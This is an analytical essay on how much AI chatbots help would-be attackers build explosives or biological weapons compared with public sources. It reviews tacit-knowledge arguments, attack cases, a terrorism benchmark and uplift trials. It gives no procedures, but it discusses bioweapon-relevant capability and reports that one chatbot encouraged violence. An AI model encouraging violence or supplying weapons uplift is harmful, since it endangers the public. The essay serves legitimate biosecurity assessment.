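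Conway, Parker and Looney note that many academics credit such magazines with a role in attacks by lone terrorists, while others doubt that people can learn bomb-making from a guide. Someone skeptical that AI adds much danger can argue that a free magazine article was enough for the Boston bombers. Someone more worried can answer that anybody could download the article for years and very few readers produced a working bomb, so readers must have lacked something that a better guide might supply. But most of them may not have wanted to kill anyone. Nobody knows how many readers seriously tried to build a bomb and gave up, so we can't tell which explanation is right.

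### What a manual leaves out

The missing ingredient may be tacit knowledge, such as a cook's feel for when dough is ready, which a recipe conveys badly. In *Beyond the Internet*, Kenney (2010) applied this idea to terrorism. He distinguished *techne*, abstract technical knowledge that a manual can set out in steps, from *mētis*, practical know-how that people acquire by doing and that varies from place to place. Kenney concluded that the Internet spread plenty of *techne* but little *mētis*, which may be why al-Qaeda had made so little use of it for training.

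His evidence came from court documents and five months of fieldwork in Britain and Spain, where he interviewed militants and officials. The National Institute of Justice's *Organizational Learning and Islamic Militancy* (2010) contrasts the medical doctors whose car bombs failed in London and Glasgow in 2007 with the petty criminals whose bombs killed 56 people in London in 2005, including themselves. Two of the 2005 bombers had trained in Pakistan. Several of the men behind the 2004 Madrid train bombings had experience in drug trafficking, and one was a former miner who could get explosives. Would-be terrorists also need to practice, but practicing attracts attention.

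Kenney's use of *mētis* includes ordinary local knowledge as well as manual skill. Two of the September 11 hijackers had fought in Bosnia but struggled to rent an apartment in California and learn English. A chatbot could probably help with those problems, since it translates and explains everyday arrangements well. It could do less for someone who has never handled the materials.

Biology may demand more of this skill because living organisms behave unpredictably. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefense scholar at George Mason University, interviewed former American and Soviet bioweapons scientists. Her most useful example for the AI debate, which she gives in Hear This Idea's *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, is a Soviet anthrax weapon. The institute that developed it sent another institute about 400 pages of documentation and a sample. The second institute tried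 to produce the weapon for two years and failed. The original developers then came to help in person, but the work took three more years and the result still differed from the original.

This case counts against manuals, but also against high hopes for tutors, since the work took three years even with the best possible tutors on site. But a military program needs reliable large-scale production, and a terrorist might settle for much less. The Soviet record is therefore better evidence of how hard it is to build an arsenal than of how likely a single small attack is.

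Ben Ouagrham-Gormley also described a young researcher from Belgium who spent about a year in a New York laboratory learning one technique. He mastered it but could not repeat it at home, perhaps because the water was different. She argued more generally that new technology solves some problems and creates others, and that a user without expertise cannot tell which kind he has. She did not rule out that AI could contribute to a weapon, but when the interviewer proposed an assistant that could look at a dish of cells and judge whether they were healthy, she doubted that a machine could capture that kind of knowledge and thought a human would always have to be involved.

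Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2012) argues in *Barriers to bioweapons* that secrecy makes the problem worse, because covert programs restrict the spread of knowledge among their own members. Scientists who aren't allowed to discuss their work can't find the colleague who has already solved their problem. A model might matter more here than in an open laboratory, though its user would still have to practice. A secretive person can consult it without confiding in anyone, especially if it is an open-weight model running on his own computer.

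### If words are enough

Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, dispute the idea that tacit knowledge protects us. Their main example is Anders Breivik, the Norwegian ultranationalist who bombed government offices in Oslo in 2011. He had no scientific training and learned to make his explosives from online sources. Brent and McKelvey consider his work at least as complicated as the laboratory manipulations used with animal viruses, according to *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), a commentary on their paper. They break technical success into elements that people can put into words, and argue that knowledge is no longer tacit once someone does so.

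They then questioned three models from 2024, Llama 3.1 405B, ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and judged that all three gave accurate guidance on recovering live poliovirus from synthetic DNA. This is evidence about the quality of the text, but it does not show that a novice could have followed it in a laboratory. Nor does success with difficult chemistry prove that the same person could work with a virus, because that work can fail for reasons nobody can see.

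Their argument can also support either side. If written guidance is enough, then one common reason to discount AI help, that the real obstacle is hands-on skill, is much weaker. But Breivik had no chatbot, and his case shows that public sources were already enough for at least one very persistent person, which is roughly what the skeptics have been saying. If written guidance is not enough, the skeptics can instead argue that a chatbot isn't enough either, because it also provides only text.

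A model can give much uplift only if some useful knowledge lies between these two cases, meaning knowledge that someone can put into words but that manuals omit or readers can't find when they need it. Such knowledge almost certainly exists. An experienced cook watching a beginner can explain why the sauce has separated, although no cookbook could list every way to ruin it. Breivik's notes describe problems of this kind, since he repeatedly had to choose between alternatives and work out why something had gone wrong. He managed it through persistence, and a model might let less persistent people do the same. Brent and McKelvey disagree with Ben Ouagrham-Gormley mainly about how much of the missing knowledge in biology is of this kind.

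### What a tutor might add

A tutor is valuable partly because it can choose sources, since a novice has no good way to rank the many texts that go by the Cookbook's name. The informant in New York did this by replacing a textbook with a bookmarked page. A model can do it too, unless it invents references, as the 2023 models did in the study by Gopal and colleagues.

A reader can also ask a tutor what a word means, or what to do if he can't carry out a step. The tutor can fit the answer to what the reader knows and owns, while the author of a manual has to guess what an average reader needs. Help with diagnosing a failure is probably the most valuable, because it comes when a reader working alone would otherwise stop. But the diagnosis depends heavily on what the user reports. A beginner may not notice the detail that matters, and a photograph doesn't convey a smell or how hard someone pressed.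 The Belfer Center lists help with troubleshooting, and with knowledge that once took decades to acquire through experience, among the most immediate ways that language models could lower barriers to misuse in biology.

Encouragement is different because it can change whether a person tries at all. Judge Luttig saw it even in a printed book, *Hit Man*. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley says that scientists persist through repeated failure much more readily once they have seen someone else succeed. A model can assure a user that a result is possible but cannot demonstrate it. It can also argue against the plan, which no manual does. SOFX's *Eight of Ten AI Chatbots Assisted Teen Users Planning Violent Attacks* reports that Anthropic's Claude actively discouraged violence 76% of the time in tests of ten chatbots by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. One other chatbot explicitly encouraged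 it. An interactive guide could therefore raise or lower the number of attacks, depending on how its developer trained it.

The Department of Justice found that in August 1996 a member of an Internet newsgroup asked for the recipe for a military explosive. The next day someone posted a formula, warning that it was probably too difficult to make in a kitchen. Another member complained that an earlier recipe had nearly blown his arms off. Someone replied that he should "quit sniveling" and not cook at home next time. Public information in 1996 already included answers from strangers, so a fair baseline for AI should include people who answer such questions online today.

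Still, the second exchange shows how poor that help could be. The man reported a failure and got an insult instead of a diagnosis. He also had to ask in public, where anyone, including the police, could read his question. A chatbot answers in seconds and does not lose patience. Other users never see the conversation, although the company running the chatbot may keep a record.

### A test against web search

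Adam Hadley, director of the London non-profit Tech Against Terrorism, has contrasted the Cookbook's availability online with a model that privately recreates it, adds technical information and then coaches the reader. In July 2026 the organisation published a pilot benchmark that tried to measure how much help models add to public sources. *AI Terrorism Blind Spot* (2026) reports that staff put almost 2,500 prompts to 27 models, which refused outright in 57% of their answers. Graders judged that about a third of the answers gave usable help beyond what is easily found by web search.

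To set the baseline, the organization had an AI agent run equivalent web searches and gathered what a competent person could find in a comparable time. It then graded the difference between the models' answers and this baseline. On chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons, 15 of the 27 models gave at least one answer that went beyond the baseline. Nine gave answers that the graders considered technically accurate and practical enough to act on.

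The pilot's great strength is that it compares models directly with public sources, which Gopal and colleagues did not do. But a model that answers many questions can easily meet a standard of "at least one" answer above the baseline. Suppose a model faces 30 questions about such weapons and graders wrongly place 2% of its answers above the baseline. The chance that it is counted by mistake is 1 − 0.98³⁰, or about 45%, so about 12 of 27 models would be. The real number of questions and error rate may be quite different, and the nine models with accurate, practical answers are harder to attribute to grading error. The example shows only that the count of 15 depends heavily on careful grading.

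A person planning an attack can search for weeks, and would find more than a search agent with a shorter time limit. But a good search agent probably finds more than a frightened or confused novice would, so the baseline may be too strict or too lenient depending on the attacker.

Tech Against Terrorism calls its results a deliberately conservative floor, because it asked single questions, only in English, and covered 26 of 151 kinds of misuse. That is fair for how often models would help, but it is less clear that the results are a floor for uplift, because nobody tried to use the answers. The pilot also tested models only as manuals, since nobody asked a follow-up question or told the model that something had failed. It therefore did not test Hadley's point about coaching, which is the main difference between a tutor and the Cookbook.

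### Attacks in which someone used a chatbot

On 1 January 2025 Matthew Livelsberger, a US Army Special Forces soldier, shot himself in a rented Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas just before it exploded. Seven people had minor injuries. The local sheriff said Livelsberger had used ChatGPT in his planning, and called this a "game-changer". OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, replied that the model had given him information publicly available on the internet, along with warnings against illegal activity.

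OpenAI responded to a real attack with the "just Google it" argument, which is fairly persuasive in this case. Livelsberger was an experienced soldier with better sources of advice than most people. The chatbot may have saved him time, but nothing in the public record suggests he would have failed without it.

On 17 May 2025, Guy Edward Bartkus blew up a car outside a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, killing himself and injuring four people. The FBI said he had asked an AI chat program about explosives. It also arrested Daniel Park and accused him of sending Bartkus large quantities of explosive material, staying at Bartkus's home for about two weeks, and running experiments with him in the garage. Bartkus therefore had materials, practice and a companion as well as a chatbot. Park died in custody that June, before a trial could establish who had taught what to whom.

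Finnish court records show that a 16-year-old used ChatGPT to research a stabbing attack, according to SOFX. If the chatbot had any effect, it was more likely on his planning or resolve than on his ability to make a weapon, since a knife takes no technical skill to obtain or use.

Tech Against Terrorism counts more than 30 public cases of terrorism, extremism or mass violence in which AI served as an operational assistant, involving at least 11 tools and more than 70 deaths. The count shows that attackers use these models, which some skeptics had treated as hypothetical, but it doesn't show how many of the deaths, if any, would have been avoided without AI. As chatbots become an ordinary way to look things up, more attackers will have consulted one even if the advice makes no difference, just as bombers in the 1990s increasingly had files from the Internet.

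The count may also miss cases of real uplift. Someone who runs an open-weight model on his own computer leaves no record with a company, and police may never recover the conversation. If they do, the chat log could be better evidence than a book on a shelf. It might show that a person had failed to solve a problem with a search engine and got past it only after the model explained it. The public accounts of Las Vegas and Palm Springs include no such evidence.

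## What trials comparing AI access with the internet found

### "Just Google it" as a control group

An uplift trial gives the same task to people with an AI model and people without one, then compares the results. The people without a model are the internet-only control group, and they search the web, as skeptics say an attacker could do anyway. The AI group also has internet access, since a real user would have both. If the organizers assign people at random, talent and persistence should be about equal in both groups, so a large difference in results probably comes from the model.

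AI answers in search results make it harder to keep AI out of the control group. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, told control participants to search with Google's "Web" tab, which leaves those answers out. They could not rule out that some participants secretly used a chatbot, but most people doing the written tasks were hourly staff who earned nothing extra for a good score. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, used firewalls on each device and on the network. Four of their 76 control participants still admitted to occasionally using AI, but excluding them did not change any conclusions.

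Hong and colleagues also blocked email and chat, and let participants read forums but not post. These rules make the comparison cleaner, but they give the control group less than the real internet offers, where a beginner can ask strangers for help, as the newsgroup members did in 1996. A control group without any AI also represents only one possible baseline, the internet before capable chatbots, so it can't show what a new model adds to the models people already have.

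Laboratory trials are easier to score than planning trials. Hong and colleagues registered their main measure of success in advance, and the scientists who tested the samples did not know which group had produced them. In a planning trial, graders mark a written plan against a checklist. Nobody carries out the plan, so the score shows only whether it looks right to an expert.

### The trials of 2024

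The RAND and OpenAI trials of early 2024 both tested planning. RAND had 36 people, from novices to experts, work on plans for a biological attack. Participants used the public versions of two models, whose refusals hindered them. One model slightly lowered the scores and the other slightly raised them. OpenAI recruited 50 biologists with PhDs and 50 students, and gave some of them a research version of GPT-4 with fewer safeguards. The model raised the experts' average accuracy score by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25.

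None of these differences was statistically significant, so chance could easily have produced them. Both studies also tested models that are long outdated.

### Novices at a computer

Zhang and colleagues gave 57 novices eight sets of difficult biology tasks relevant to biosecurity and allowed up to 13 hours for the longest. The AI group could use several leading models of mid-2025, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and later Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and could check one model's answer against another's. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87.

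The 4.16 figure is an odds ratio, which is easy to misread. Accuracy rose roughly 3.5-fold, from about 5% to a little over 17%, while the odds rose from about 1 right answer for every 19 wrong ones to about 4 for every 19. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, mistakenly repeats 4.16 as a ratio of accuracy. Correcting this doesn't change the conclusion much, because even the bottom of the interval means the odds more than doubled, so chance is a poor explanation.

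Scores were low partly because several of the tests give credit only for picking every correct statement and no wrong one. One of these, the Virology Capabilities Test, poses practical laboratory problems. On it, novices with the internet scored 5.1%, novices with AI 27.7%, and expert virologists 22.2%. Novices with AI beat the experts on three of the four sets of tasks that had expert scores. But the experts had 15 to 30 minutes a question and no AI, so these results don't show how the novices would compare with experts who also had AI.

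The models alone often did better than the novices who used them. On a test of molecular biology, the best model scored 49% on its own, while novices with access to models scored 25%. Some novices must have asked poor questions or overruled a correct answer, and people could get better at using the models even if the models didn't improve. By September 2026, Anthropic had reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 scored 58% on the Virology Capabilities Test, more than double the score of the test's expert baseline group.

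Novices did no better with AI on one set of tasks, a long virology design problem, where they scored 53% with it and 58% without it. Everyone had received the key published paper at the start, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that this removed the need to search for the right literature, leaving participants only to read it. If they are right, much of a model's value to a novice lies in finding the right source, and it adds little for someone who already has it. That would strengthen the skeptics' case for attackers who already know the literature, but weaken it for everyone else. The evidence is weak, though, because the organizers accidentally left out part of the participants' instructions and some models refused to answer.

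The trial has two other weaknesses. Ten people did all the written and multiple-choice work, which made up six of the eight sets, and they alternated between AI and the internet from task to task. Zhang and colleagues also concluded that safeguards hardly hinder misuse, because 89.6% of participants with AI gave no sign of trouble with the models' safeguards. But those participants were answering test questions, and someone who openly asks for a weapon may get a very different response.

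### Anthropic's own trials

Anthropic reports uplift trials in its system cards, the documents it publishes with new models. According to Zhang and colleagues, Anthropic's 2025 trials of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4 with novices found notable uplift in planning how to acquire a biological weapon, and the results contributed to the stricter safeguards on Claude Opus 4. Zhang and colleagues also criticize earlier uplift studies for having as few as eight to ten participants.

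The system card for Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, describes a trial whose participants had more training. Anthropic gave biologists with PhDs but no weapons background 16 hours to write a complete protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Graders checked each protocol for 18 critical failures, any one of which would ruin the procedure. The 12 participants who used Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, and their protocols were significantly better than those of six participants who had only the internet.

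Nobody produced a protocol that would have worked, and even the best one had two critical failures. A lower average number of failures therefore matters only if the user can find and fix those that remain, or if the next model removes them. Anthropic adds that even a perfect protocol would be hard to carry out. Results from groups this small also vary. Ten users of Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6 failures, more than the 5.6 averaged by an earlier group using the older Opus 4.5, although the earlier group could spread its 16 hours over an extra day.

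Anthropic measures uplift against the tools of 2023, when models were much weaker. This choice of baseline avoids the boiling-frog problem.

In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 gave non-experts significant uplift in chemistry over an internet-only group, but it did not state the size of the effect. Five non-expert teams that used the model to plan a biological catastrophe reported moderate to high uplift on most steps, but reviewers found critical gaps in every plan. The company's position had changed little by September. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released that month, treats the model as capable of meaningful help with known chemical and biological weapons but not with new ones.

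### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Hong and colleagues ran the largest wet-lab trial so far. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 novices came to a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for 39 four-hour sessions. Most were undergraduates, about half of them in biological fields, and nobody had more than two weeks of relevant hands-on experience. They had to use low-risk materials to complete five tasks that together resemble the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The organizers told them the goal of each task but not the method, and made them choose supplies from a list that included useless ones.

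The main measure was whether participants completed all three core tasks. Four of 77 people in the AI group did, as did five of 76 in the control group. Active Site, the nonprofit that ran the trial, published the results for each task.

| Task | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Growing human cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
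| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA (extension) | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The P value for the last row is 0.759. If AI made no difference, chance would produce a result at least this favorable to the AI group about three times in four. The clearest sign of help was in growing cells, where the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked, more people in the AI group reached the step.

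Only nine people finished, so one or two lucky participants could have reversed the main result. Hong and colleagues therefore pooled the data from all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI multiplies a novice's chance of success at a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

If 10 in 100 novices complete a task with the internet alone, the best estimate is that about 14 would complete it with AI, with an interval from about 7 to about 26. AI might therefore have lowered the success rate, made no difference, or more than doubled it. A fivefold or tenfold improvement is very unlikely for these models, tasks and users. Hong and colleagues put the probability of at least some benefit at 85.5%. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the measure they registered in advance.

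In the control group, five people with no AI, no teacher and almost no experience completed the core tasks using Google, YouTube and similar sources. Skeptics can fairly say that public information was enough for these five, although the other 71 failed. Everyone in the group also had a fully equipped laboratory stocked with the right supplies, which an attacker would have to arrange.

Before this trial, the main wet-lab evidence was a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, in which ten employees with no laboratory experience attempted a standard genetic engineering task in bacteria. The results favored the group with an AI model, but the difference was not statistically significant. A trial that small was unlikely to produce a significant result, because if ten people are split evenly, one group needs at least four more successes than the other to reach the usual threshold.

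### Why AI helped less in the laboratory

Tacit knowledge is the obvious explanation for the gap between the two large trials, since someone who gets answers about cells from a model still has to keep the cells alive. Both groups in the laboratory trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, perhaps because videos show how to do the work by hand. But more than half of the control group managed to grow cells, which specialists had expected to be hard because it depends on this kind of skill. Manual skill may be easier to learn from public sources than many people thought, at least with eight weeks and unlimited attempts.

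A reanalysis points to bad advice as well. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), with colleagues at SecureBio and RAND, examined the AI group's chat logs and notebooks for the DNA assembly task. Participants first had to work out at a computer which materials to combine. The original analysis counted 56 people as having requested the right materials. Only 12 of them succeeded, so manual skill looked like the main obstacle. But many of the 56 had also requested wrong materials. In their last attempt, only 29 people used a combination and a method that could have worked.

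Twelve successes out of 29 is 41%, about twice the rate the original count implied. Rodriguez and colleagues present this as an upper estimate, since those who chose wrongly might have failed at the lab work anyway. They may also have been the weaker participants. Still, the models frequently gave wrong advice on a problem that required no manual skill. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the same mistakes and answer badly written questions better. If bad advice caused much of the failure, repeating the trial with current models would probably show more uplift.

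The participants' skill with the models is harder to assess. Everyone received four hours of training, but 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photograph, even though photographs might have helped them diagnose problems. Heavier use did not predict success at growing cells, so telling people to ask more questions would probably not have helped. Over the eight weeks, the AI group became less convinced that the models helped them, while the control group became more convinced that AI would have helped.

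Refusals probably don't explain the result, because the models in the laboratory trial ran without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. The trial therefore estimates how much the models could help a novice, which may be more help than an ordinary customer would have got.

Low statistical power may also explain some of the apparent gap. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 people with strong forecasting records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists, who forecast rates of 12% and 27%. At the rates that actually occurred, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The forecasters were wrong about novices' success rates in both groups, and probably about how much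 AI would help, but the trial can't rule out an effect as large as the one they predicted.

Luca Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, wrote for the research organization METR that four leading models came out while the trial was running. He proposes repeating such trials about twice a year and relying on faster tests in between. The proposal depends on developers being able to tighten their safeguards if a later trial finds a problem. As Righetti recognizes, they can't do this after an irreversible release, such as that of an open-weight model.

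### Novices and trained people

All of the wet-lab evidence concerns novices, who may be the wrong people to study. If a novice had a 0.1% chance of completing a difficult project and a trained biologist had a 10% chance, a model that quadrupled the novice's chance would add 0.3 percentage points, while one that raised the biologist's chance by half would add 5. Novices would then account for more of the added danger only if more than about 17 times as many of them tried.

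Novices far outnumber biologists, and a biologist who could succeed without AI contributes mainly to the risk that exists without it. So the argument depends on who would attempt an attack, which no uplift trial measures. It also depends on whether trained people gain something from a model, and the planning evidence suggests they might. In OpenAI's 2024 trial, experts gained more than students, though neither gain was significant. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that experts in neighboring fields can use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge, while those already in the right field mostly gain speed, breadth and help with troubleshooting.

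Anthropic tested something close to this with a defensive task, protecting a crop from an engineered disease. Biologists, some of them specialists in plant disease and others generalists, worked with people skilled at using AI models. With Mythos 5, Anthropic found that two of the three generalist teams beat all three specialist teams. With Mythos 5.1, the specialists came out slightly ahead, but graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of team apart. Every team had a model, so the exercise did not directly measure uplift over the internet. It suggests that trained biologists can use a model to make up for much of the specialist knowledge they lack.

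Training also helps people notice when a model is wrong. In the tests of Mythos 5.1, users who knew how to challenge the model caught more of its errors, while others carried the errors into their plans. So although a novice may improve more on a test, having started from almost nothing, a trained person may still be more likely to end up with something that works.

A literature review in May 2026 found no wet-lab trial comparing experts with and without AI, and none appears to have come out since. Righetti expects such trials to be substantially harder to run, because expert teams are difficult to recruit and success in original research is difficult to define. The closest substitute is what scientists say about their own work. In *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, Hall describes a survey by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT in which researchers reported using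 AI heavily but getting less help from it in the laboratory. The survey records their impressions and has no control group.
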